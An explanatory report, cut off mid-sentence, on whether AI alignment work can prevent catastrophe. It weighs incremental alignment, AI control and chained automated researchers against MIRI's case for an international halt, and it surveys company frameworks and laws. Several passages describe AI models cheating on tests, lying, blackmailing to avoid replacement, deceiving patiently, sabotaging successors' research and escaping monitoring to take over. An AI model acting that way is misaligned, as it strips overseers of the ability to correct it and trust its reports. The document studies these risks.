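# Is AI alignment work enough to prevent catastrophe, or does it leave the status quo in place?

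## Alignment, catastrophic risk and what counts as the status quo

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system try to do what its developers or users intend. Many people who fear that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity see it as the main practical response. Researchers train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, test them for deception and study their inner workings. Many of these researchers work for companies that continue to build more capable models. Some critics who share the fear reject this response, arguing that if the danger is world-ending, making each new model somewhat safer while continuing to build them amounts to accepting the course that leads to catastrophe.

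The blogger Scott Alexander described this split in September 2025, in his Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in the field. Alexander puts most people in AI safety, including himself, on one side. They think there is some chance, perhaps 5, 15 or 30 percent, that AI turns against humanity catastrophically. They also think AI is coming whatever they do, and that pushing too hard to delay it carries its own risks. So they want to build a foundation now by keeping AI companies honest and transparent, helping the more responsible ones stay competitive, and funding research into what goals AI systems have. They plan to decide what to do next once the frightening systems are close enough to understand and the public is readier to act.

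According to Alexander, MIRI thinks this is like wearing a hard hat to protect against an asteroid. He guesses that its staff put the chance of extinction at around 95 to 99 percent. They want governments to immediately ban all research into making AI more capable.

The gap between those percentages explains only part of the disagreement. The incrementalist plan depends on the danger becoming clear while there is still time to act, and MIRI does not expect a warning clear enough to rely on. Even someone who puts the risk at 15 percent therefore needs to explain what will be ready when the danger becomes clear.

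### The main terms

Alignment here means only that a system tries to do what people intend. An aligned system may still fail through incompetence, and it may do great harm if the person instructing it wants harm, which is misuse. Some writers also use the word for AI with good values, or for a good outcome for society as a whole, and a technique that achieves alignment in the narrow sense may do little to achieve it in these broader senses. Even narrow alignment is unsolved. As Astral Codex Ten summarises the basic worry, developers do not really understand how to give an AI specific goals, and have added superficial tendencies towards compliance and trusted that the systems are too limited for mistakes to matter much.

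That trust would end with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. People most fear an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain decisive power over humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a single system that escapes its developer, gets money and computing power by hacking, and releases a disease. Alexander prefers the less dramatic story in *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. In it, a system becomes misaligned during testing and nobody corrects it. The company releases it for the usual reasons, and people gradually hand it control of the economy because doing so makes economic sense.

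In this report, "catastrophic risk" means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term similarly in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. California law sets a much lower threshold. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident has to involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. This definition includes extinction,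 but a company could manage the smaller risks it covers very well and do little about the largest. The existence of a law on "catastrophic risk" is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the largest risks are being addressed.

### What alignment work supplies

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) names three "security factors" on which the safe development of advanced AI depends. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the risk a given step involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer, slow or stop the growth of capabilities when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

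Alignment work mainly contributes to safety progress. Some of it also helps with risk evaluation, since a test that catches a model deceiving its developers can help them find what to repair and help everyone else judge how serious the risk is. Alignment work contributes very little to restraint. A bad test result can give a company or a government a reason to stop, but it does not give anyone the authority to stop a rival or the means to check that the rival has stopped.

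At each stage of AI development, the work needed to make the next generation of systems safe has to be finished before anyone builds that generation. Alignment research shortens this work, restraint allows more time for it, and evaluation shows whether it is ahead of development. AI systems can now do some of the alignment research themselves. Carlsmith considers this very important because human researchers are too scarce and too slow, but he adds that it still matters how much time those systems have.

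Carlsmith argues that if people grant that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing AI development, but still oppose building the ability to slow it, their position in those scenarios amounts to "then our plan is to die". His case is strongest for having the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes", and he is not asking for an immediate halt. He thinks the hard questions are about whether any real version would work.

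Alexander's list of incrementalist projects mainly addresses two of these three factors. Research into AI goals is safety progress, and honesty and transparency help with risk evaluation. He mentions restraint only at the end, as something to decide about later, but a later decision to stop would require the ability to restrain AI development.

### The present course in December 2026

In the status quo, companies compete to build stronger AI, pay for some safety work, and decide largely for themselves when to stop. The leading developers employ safety teams and publish frameworks describing which capabilities would worry them and how they would respond. Anthropic currently aims to assess its models' alignment systematically and keep complete logs of its critical AI-development activities, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It also publishes risk reports and aims to have outside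 experts review them. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends what safeguards each model needs.

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its framework by dropping a pledge to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the pledge as a binary trigger. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping it is that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

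The version in effect since July 2026 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. In that case, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic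 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the change as giving up on hard commitments and barriers to release, but praised the company for admitting it.

OpenAI's rules have a similar structure. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. Fortune (2025) reported that the same revision allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

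These rules were tested in the summer of 2026. In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattack capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company temporarily slowed its scaling, including a two-week pause in part of its training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also begun rewriting the framework, as models were approaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. So a company under competitive pressure can slow down voluntarily, but OpenAI decided when to do so and for how long, and it is now revising the rules.

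Binding law has begun to sit on top of these promises, most fully in the European Union. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces the central duties of the EU AI Act for the most advanced general-purpose models. Their providers must evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Loss of control is among the risks covered, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, gain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (The EU has postponed many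 of the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, but those concern particular applications and not the frontier models themselves.)

The Act also has a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show compliance, and it contains something close to a stopping rule. Under the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. Each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", but it must justify them, include a safety margin and send its reasoning to the AI Office.

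How much this constrains anyone depends on how hard the AI Office pushes back, and the office is small. The journalist Joana Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, put its staff at 145, with 38 on the AI safety team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta has not and must satisfy the Commission some other way.

In the United States, the rules come from the states. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Reportable incidents include an alignment failure in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. But the law sets no level of risk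 at which a developer must stop, and a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state also does not routinely check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

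Illinois has gone further on that point. In July 2026 its governor signed the first law in the country to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the auditors will check whether companies have met their own standards. Meeting those standards does not show that they are good enough. The law takes effect in January 2027, but many of its main duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which has comparable disclosure duties, also takes effect in January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026).

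### Two charges and a test

People who object to incremental alignment work often make two complaints together. The first is that the work is too weak for the danger. MIRI, for example, thinks the plausible gains in corporate responsibility, regulation and research fall short by orders of magnitude. The second is that the work doesn't change the course of development, so companies add a safety team but build the same systems at much the same speed as they would have anyway.

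Whether a measure prevents catastrophe is a separate question from whether it changes the status quo. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy and the companies' present methods are adequate, alignment work will have been enough without changing the pace or direction of AI. If one cautious company shut down its research tomorrow while its competitors carried on, that company would have changed course drastically, but the danger might be about as large as before. Anthropic uses this second argument to defend its weaker pledge.

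The complaints also call for different evidence. Whether alignment work is too weak depends on how hard the technical problem is and how fast the methods improve relative to the models, about which experts disagree widely. Whether it leaves the course unchanged is a question about conduct, which can largely be answered from the public record. The two complaints coincide if, as MIRI believes, no achievable amount of alignment work can keep up at the present pace of AI development. In that case, a response is too weak if it leaves the pace unchanged.

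Labels such as "moderate" and "incrementalist" hide much of what a position proposes, so it helps to ask of every position what it recommends that nobody is already doing, and under what conditions it would require development to stop.

Whether a request to AI companies goes beyond the status quo depends on when it is made. In 2025 Alexander joked that he spent his own efforts urging OpenAI to be "25% more transparent or whatever". Asking for published safety frameworks was then partly asking for something new. California now requires them, so asking for no more than that in December 2026 means asking companies to obey the law. Regular outside checks on whether a framework is strict enough would still go beyond the status quo in the United States.

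MIRI has the simplest position on when to halt AI development, since it would stop everyone now. Anthropic will commit to delay if it is clearly ahead or if its rivals are demonstrably careful. Under the European Code, a company should stop when the risk is unacceptable, but it may propose what counts as unacceptable. Alexander's incrementalists would decide when the danger is closer. That counts as a condition only if they can say what evidence would settle the matter and who could then make the other companies stop too.

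## The case that continued alignment work can be enough

Most people who think continued alignment work could be enough think humans will never have to align a superintelligence directly, and they do not claim to know how. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. He reasons that if humans could in principle work out how to align superintelligence, a system with their abilities can too.

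This has been a company plan since at least 2023, when Leike and Ilya Sutskever started a "Superalignment" team at OpenAI. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's four-year plan to build a trustworthy, human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and Leike left for Anthropic, but work on the plan continued.

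### How the chain works

The philosopher William MacAskill made this case briefly in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In MacAskill's account, humans first try to align or control AI somewhat below human level. If that works, they and that AI together try to align or control AI at around human level. Humans and both earlier systems then work on AI somewhat above human level, and so on up to superintelligence. MacAskill therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether humans can align a strong superintelligence.

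The option of control makes the first step easier. Control means using safeguards, such as having other models monitor a system's work, to stop the system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. A developer could therefore get useful research out of AGI- without being sure that its goals are right.

Safety work has to stay ahead of each new system. AI labour can speed up that work, but it can also speed up capability research. Carlsmith calls these effects feedback loops in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, and the result depends on which loop runs faster.

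*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes two ways a weaker system could build a stronger one that people can trust. In the more demanding one, developers create agents they could trust with any amount of power, comparable to copies of the most trustworthy and competent people alive, and direct them to solve the remaining problems. These agents would have to pass what the essay calls the "god emperor test", which means they would keep democratic institutions in charge even if given absolute power. The essay concedes that most humans would fail this test.

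The easier version starts with AI agents that reliably follow instructions on machine-learning research tasks that would take a human expert twelve months. Developers ask them to build a system that can be trusted with 24-month tasks, then ask that system to build one that also follows instructions in other fields. After many rounds, the agents might pass the test that the first ones would have failed. This works only if building a trustworthy 24-month agent would take a human expert about twelve months, and if the twelve-month agents can judge work they could not do themselves. Many of them could work together to grade one stronger agent. They could also collect hard forecasting questions whose outcomes are already known, hide the answers, and grade the stronger agent's predictions.

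The essay describes a "basin of instruction following," in which a partly aligned system helps to produce a more aligned one. If the basin is wide, human researchers only have to get AI systems somewhere inside it.

### Why its supporters expect it to hold

This case depends heavily on progress being gradual. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a failure should be small enough to survive and learn from. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He does not expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage over all others, because new models need so much capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed a very smooth trend.

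Leike gives an example of a failure that researchers saw early and fixed. In the first half of 2025, models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) were cheating on coding tests and lying, and most of them would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo. Anthropic then made training data aimed at the blackmail and similar behaviour, and its tests found almost none of this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, or in later models. He takes this as a sign that simple interventions work well. But he says the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode", because researchers can read and understand what the models produce.

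AI labour is also cheap and plentiful. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of the best and most trustworthy researchers, each running at ten times human speed. Together they would do 100,000 researcher-years of work each year, and the essay predicts they would surpass the field's entire output to date within months. Extra copies add less when research has to happen in sequence, but the higher speed would still fit ten years of consecutive thinking into one. By January 2026, Claude was already writing almost all of the research code for Leike's team.

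The same labour would also speed up capability research. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the world will get three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger acceleration. If new generations now arrive every six months, a fourfold speed-up would bring one about every six weeks. Far more AI labour could go into checking each generation, but people would have much less time to look at the results and decide whether to go on. MacAskill considers this acceleration the key challenge and wants ways to slow it, as part of a wider programme. So even he does not expect the chain to hold at whatever speed competition produces.

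### How small risks add up

Each step could be quite safe and the whole chain still dangerous. Suppose it takes ten generations to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and each has a 2 percent chance of an alignment failure that nobody corrects. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so that success at one step has no bearing on the next. The chain holds only if all ten steps hold, and the chance that at least one fails is

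1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18,

or about 18 percent. With a 1 percent risk per generation the total is about 10 percent, and with 5 percent it is about 40 percent.

The numbers are invented, but they help in interpreting real estimates. MacAskill describes the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high, and gives 1 to 40 percent as an example. In this simple model, a total risk of 40 percent corresponds to 5 percent per generation, and a total risk of 1 percent corresponds to 0.1 percent per generation. Someone who puts the total risk near 1 percent and expects about ten risky steps is therefore assuming that each step works about 99.9 percent of the time.

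Independence is an unrealistic assumption, because developers will probably reuse much the same methods from one generation to the next. In the extreme case, a single unknown fact about those methods determines the outcome of all ten steps, and the total risk is 2 percent. In a less extreme case, which may be closer to the truth, there is a 90 percent chance that the methods are good, with a 0.5 percent risk per generation, and a 10 percent chance that they are poor, with a 15.5 percent risk. The average risk at the first step is still 2 percent, but the total risk is about 12.5 percent, and roughly two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the methods are poor. Finding out early whether the methods are poor would then be worth more than making good methods slightly better.

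Correlation does much more harm when it links a system to whatever is checking it. A 2 percent risk of uncorrected failure might combine a 20 percent chance that training goes wrong with a 10 percent chance that the checkers miss it. If the checkers are closely related to the system and share its blind spots, they might miss half of the failures. The risk per generation then rises to 10 percent and the total to 65 percent. A reader commenting on Leike's essay thinks automated research is heading for this problem. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, and that protection weakens if one model or a few similar ones do most of the research.

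If people or later systems can find and fix half of the failures before they do irreversible harm, a 2 percent risk becomes 1 percent and the total risk falls from 18 to about 10 percent. If they can fix nine in ten, the total falls to 2 percent. But the chain can also make failures worse. A misaligned system can do lasting damage even if it can't take over the world, because its developers will be using it to design its successor. If it quietly gives the successor its own goals, every later generation inherits the fault and is better able to hide it.

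The steps may also get harder. If the risk rises evenly from 0.5 percent in the first generation to 5 percent in the tenth, the total risk is about 24 percent, and more than half of it falls in the last four generations. It is hard to say whether the gaps between generations are growing, partly because the answer depends on the measure. Through 2025, the length of the tasks that AI systems could complete grew exponentially, while scores from head-to-head comparisons between models grew closer to linearly.

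### Surviving without doing it well

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argued in 2023 that humanity might avoid catastrophe even without a careful developer at every step of the chain. In his essay "Success without dignity", he imagined a future in which the AI safety community barely grows in size or influence and makes no surprising discoveries. Even then, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 percent.

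He reasoned that nobody knows how hard it is to align AI at around human level, and that it might turn out to be easy. Companies also have commercial reasons to take some fairly obvious precautions. They could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous, and have people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could also attack their own models intensively to bring out bad behaviour, partly because they fear lawsuits. If such measures worked well enough, aligned systems might greatly outnumber misaligned ones.

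After that, safety research would not have to keep pace with capabilities indefinitely. It could be enough to find one cheap method that works at every scale, or to demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose standards and monitoring. Karnofsky compared the likely safety effort to a bed net full of holes, which can still prevent malaria. He did not want anyone to relax, because if the outcome is this uncertain, every improvement raises the odds of success.

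By 2025, Karnofsky had seen more of how companies and governments were behaving. In an interview recorded that July, he told Robert Wiblin that humanity's handling of AI probably rated close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. He still gave roughly a 50% chance of things going well even if people stay reckless, but he saw no way to make the risk really low without government policy. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and says he is not a neutral party.

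Karnofsky's argument therefore gives reasons to think that survival is possible with poor preparation and that modest work can make it more likely, which is a weaker claim than that alignment work is enough. A 50% chance of survival would be a catastrophic safety record in any other industry, and he agrees that people are taking far more risk than they should.

### Even a steam engine needs brakes

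Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be, from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to impossible. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the company, has said that if solving alignment only means training away problems that are easy to detect, the task is close to the steam engine on that scale, and he does not expect Anthropic to fail at it.

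Early steam engines often failed. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and eventually gave up trying to fix its faults. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which earlier steam machines hadn't needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Other engineers could learn from both failures, but a comparable oversight with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

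Even if alignment is fairly easy, misalignment could still cause a catastrophe in at least two ways. A company might align one model successfully, then use the same methods on a much stronger one, where they fail because of a problem that a few more weeks of work would have fixed. If the new model is clever enough to pass the tests that revealed its predecessor's flaws, the company never learns that it needed those weeks. Or the company might know exactly what to do but skip it because the work takes time and a competitor is close behind.

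Supporters of the chain answer the first scenario by denying that the jump will be so large. With small steps, each new model is only a little better at hiding its faults than the last one, and it faces many checkers that are almost as capable. MIRI replies that even with gradual progress, there is still a first time that a system could win a conflict with humanity. In a review of the MIRI book, Steven Adler compares the problem with landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere. Small steps help by improving the approximation, but they cannot remove the difference between a system that would fail if it rebelled and one that would succeed.

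The second scenario is harder for them to answer, since it depends on how companies behave. Karnofsky proposes making safety take so little effort or expense that even a hurried company will not skip it. He told Wiblin that small sacrifices can bring very large safety benefits, and that a company at the frontier is well placed to develop such measures and show that companies can adopt them and stay competitive. His model is the campaign for cage-free eggs, which Open Philanthropy funded. Campaigners won pledges from companies quickly because the pledges cost little to keep, while changing the law would have meant fighting over every line. He estimates that companies have kept about half of the pledges, perhaps more.

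That would be a good result for hens, since every pledge kept helps some of them, but it might not be nearly enough to prevent AI takeover if one careless developer can endanger everyone. Karnofsky thinks partial success would still help a lot, because the side with 90 percent of the resources usually wins and responsible companies' AI systems could detect and fight rogue ones. This holds only if defence is not much harder than attack.

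Some precautions slow a company down however efficient its tests are, such as delaying a model for three months to find out why it behaves oddly. In a close race, a company's willingness to accept that delay depends on its own restraint or on rules that also bind its rivals.

### Whether the first helpers can be trusted

Critics also say the first step in the chain assumes what needs to be proved. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI able to solve superintelligence alignment would be too clever and too dangerous to trust. They think a human-level AI would be no more able to solve the problem than humans are.

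*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that developers need agents that can be trusted with one-year research tasks, not a system that surpasses humanity's geniuses. Thousands of these agents working together may achieve what no genius could. The essay also argues that they wouldn't face a drastic change of circumstances, such as suddenly being in charge of an army, so to betray their developers they would have to disobey on tasks very similar to the ones in training. It accepts that they might learn to scheme anyway, but argues that there is no reason to be confident they will.

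One commenter replied that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. A program can catch a model that cheats by changing the tests its code has to pass. Checking whether a proposed change to an AI makes it more obedient or just better at avoiding oversight is much harder. Training on such judgements may reward whatever persuades the judge. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as though it was holding a ball, because the people grading it could not tell the difference.

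Leike replies that human researchers could still understand a human-level system's alignment research, since it is their own field. He would also start with the parts of the field where progress is measurable. For example, an automated auditor can try to provoke bad behaviour in production models, and another model can grade the results. But he concedes that Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, and made little progress. Alignment research as a whole is such a task. His fallback is to automate the engineering and leave more of the judgement to people. This would make researchers much more productive, but progress would still depend on how fast they work.

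A patient deceiver would be even harder to catch. Karnofsky points out that a misaligned AI's best strategy may be to behave well, being helpful and honest while it waits for people to hand over more and more of the economy. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of alignment. An AI that does research and wants to influence its successor can't simply wait, because it has to corrupt some of that research, and developers can look for signs of this. They can have several models repeat the same experiment, or plant opportunities for sabotage and see which models take them. Whether these checks are enough depends on how much sabotage the AI would need, and reversing the sign of a few results might take hardly any visible planning.

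Geoffrey Irving is a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he said the leading companies have broadly similar plans for keeping superintelligence under control, and that he thought the plans could work. But he thinks nobody has a strong argument that they will, and he expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. That is a reason to doubt that success on the early steps would predict success on the later ones.

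Defenders can accept most of this, because they are usually arguing against near-certain doom. The essay concludes that the MIRI book's arguments are compatible with a probability of takeover between 10 and 90 percent. Bensinger does not find even 10 percent reassuring, and writes in his reply to MacAskill that nobody would willingly put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. People who felt forced to, he adds, would be desperate for another way out. MacAskill answers that the book is not arguing for a 10 percent chance of ruin. He says he has yet to see the case that a global moratorium is the only thing that would meaningfully reduce the risk, when AI assistance, control measures and extra time might also reduce it.

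## The case for halting development until alignment is solved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects companies to build superintelligence long before anyone knows how to align it. It therefore proposes an enforced international halt to building more capable AI until researchers have solved alignment. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives the argument premise by premise and reports that the organisation's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

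Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI (quoted in Jakub Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). They do not say when this would happen, and they were not worried about the systems that existed when they wrote.

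### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that AI will not level off at human ability. In the board game Go, computers went within about a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one, even to the best. AlphaGo Zero, a system that began with no knowledge of the game, surpassed every human player after three days. MIRI expects something similar in science and engineering, because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire and a company can give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for Asterisk, objects that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time, but it has spent years in between. Her objection concerns how fast AI will pass through the human range, and is not a reason to think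 it will stop there.

MIRI also expects a superintelligence to pursue goals, meaning that it will keep changing the world until it gets a particular long-term result. It would not need feelings to do this. The chess program Stockfish always plays to win, and when its opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. MIRI argues that long, complicated tasks in the real world require the same flexible planning and persistence, so companies that train AI to finish such tasks are training it to pursue goals. Such a system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would make it less likely to succeed. It would also have a reason to gain money, computing power and influence, which help with almost any goal.

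None of this would be so dangerous if the AI's goals were good, but developers do not write those goals into it. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well, and nobody can read those numbers to find out what it is aiming at. MIRI divides the problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe even if a very capable system pursued it to the limit, and inner alignment, which means getting the chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental. It thinks developers are so far from solving it that they could not even cause a disaster in which an AI follows a badly chosen goal too literally, because the AI would not have the goal they chose.

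Engineers normally deal with problems like these by trial and error. MIRI thinks this will fail when it matters most, because many alignment problems appear only in systems that are capable enough to be dangerous. Testing a system that has no chance of taking over is like checking whether a candidate for high office would abuse power by giving them some in a board game, while they know people are watching. A misaligned system that understood its situation would behave well until it had a real chance to take over. The first system with that chance must therefore already be aligned, which MIRI calls getting it right on the "first critical try". If developers fail, MIRI expects people to lose the conflict that follows. Even by its conservative estimate, a superintelligence would be like a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans and so do almost two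 hundred years of thinking every week.

### The comparison with evolution

MIRI supports its claim about unintended goals with a comparison to human evolution. Natural selection favoured a single result, leaving copies of one's genes, but it did not produce people who want that above all. People like sex and sweet, fatty food because those desires usually led to that result in the conditions our ancestors lived in. Contraception and junk food now let people satisfy the same desires without getting the result.

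MIRI concludes that training hard for a result, even a simple and precisely specified one, need not create a mind that wants it. The mind may pick up proxies, desires that happened to produce the result during training but may lead to different results once it has new powers. The book's online supplement makes the same point without appealing to evolution, in a passage Max Harms discusses in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may care about moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks from its owner. Any of these desires would get the barn painted, but they might lead to very different behaviour if the AI became much smarter.

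A single example can show that this happens but not how often. Kraus points out that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to check progress, or invented clever tests. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accepts that a designer's foresight is a real advantage but doubts that developers will look far enough ahead. He imagines a digital copy of a person who has edited their own mind until all they want to do is accounting. Almost nothing in a model's training prepares it for such a being, just as nothing in human evolution prepared people for condoms.

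Collier adds that today's models learn from human writing, and that their motives have not been very alien when they have acted against people's interests. For example, chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps people engaged. Harms doubts that anyone knows the models' motives. The comparison with evolution supports the claim that a system can behave well in training and still have the wrong goals, but it cannot by itself justify a probability above 90 percent, which depends on how badly developers will use the advantages that evolution lacked.

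### Insufficient, not irrelevant

Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares consider present alignment research useless because superintelligence will differ so much from the systems people can study now. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Harms says this misreads them. He thinks Yudkowsky would call the work insufficient rather than irrelevant, since people can spend a long time on a very hard problem without getting close to a solution. Harms wants more people to join the field, and himself researches AI that does not seek power. He also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), calls researchers who study the inner workings of models "heroes".

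MIRI agrees with supporters of continued alignment work that the research is necessary, but disagrees about how much time it needs and whether companies should build stronger systems in the meantime. MIRI thinks the work could easily take several generations of researchers, and that money would not speed it up much. A crash programme would need people who could tell a sound proposal from a lethal one and would reject every proposal if none were sound, and MIRI thinks there are too few of them.

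Harms argues that even if AI did the research, people would still have to check the results, so this bottleneck would remain. He compares the task to cybersecurity. If an untrusted contractor writes a bank's software, verifying 90 percent of the code does not make the money safe. Yudkowsky remarked that people had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, although both were honest. Judging between proposals from AI systems that might be lying would be even harder.

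This argument also weakens the case for a halt, because experts who cannot tell which proposals are right may still disagree after twenty more years. MIRI itself says that nobody can fully test a theory of how to align superintelligence until a system has a real chance to take over. During a halt, researchers would therefore need to find a better way to judge proposals, such as a theory that predicts from a system's training how it will behave once it is powerful. MIRI says the field is nowhere near having such a theory. Extra time would probably help, and people who are not racing are freer to reject weak proposals, but nobody can say how long the halt would have to last.

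### What the draft agreement requires

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, turn the proposal into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries, and each could veto its decisions. The main limits would apply to the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

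| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training between 10^22 FLOP and those limits | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Any training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |

For training in the monitored range, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and approve the run in writing, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology.

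Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They instead limit the number of operations used in training, which anyone can count. Their ceiling is below what some companies had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models were above the ceiling in mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

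To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities where inspectors could check how it was used. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore do modest training, but building a prohibited model would be very slow.

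That protection would wear away if people kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the time until a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take only 10^22 is

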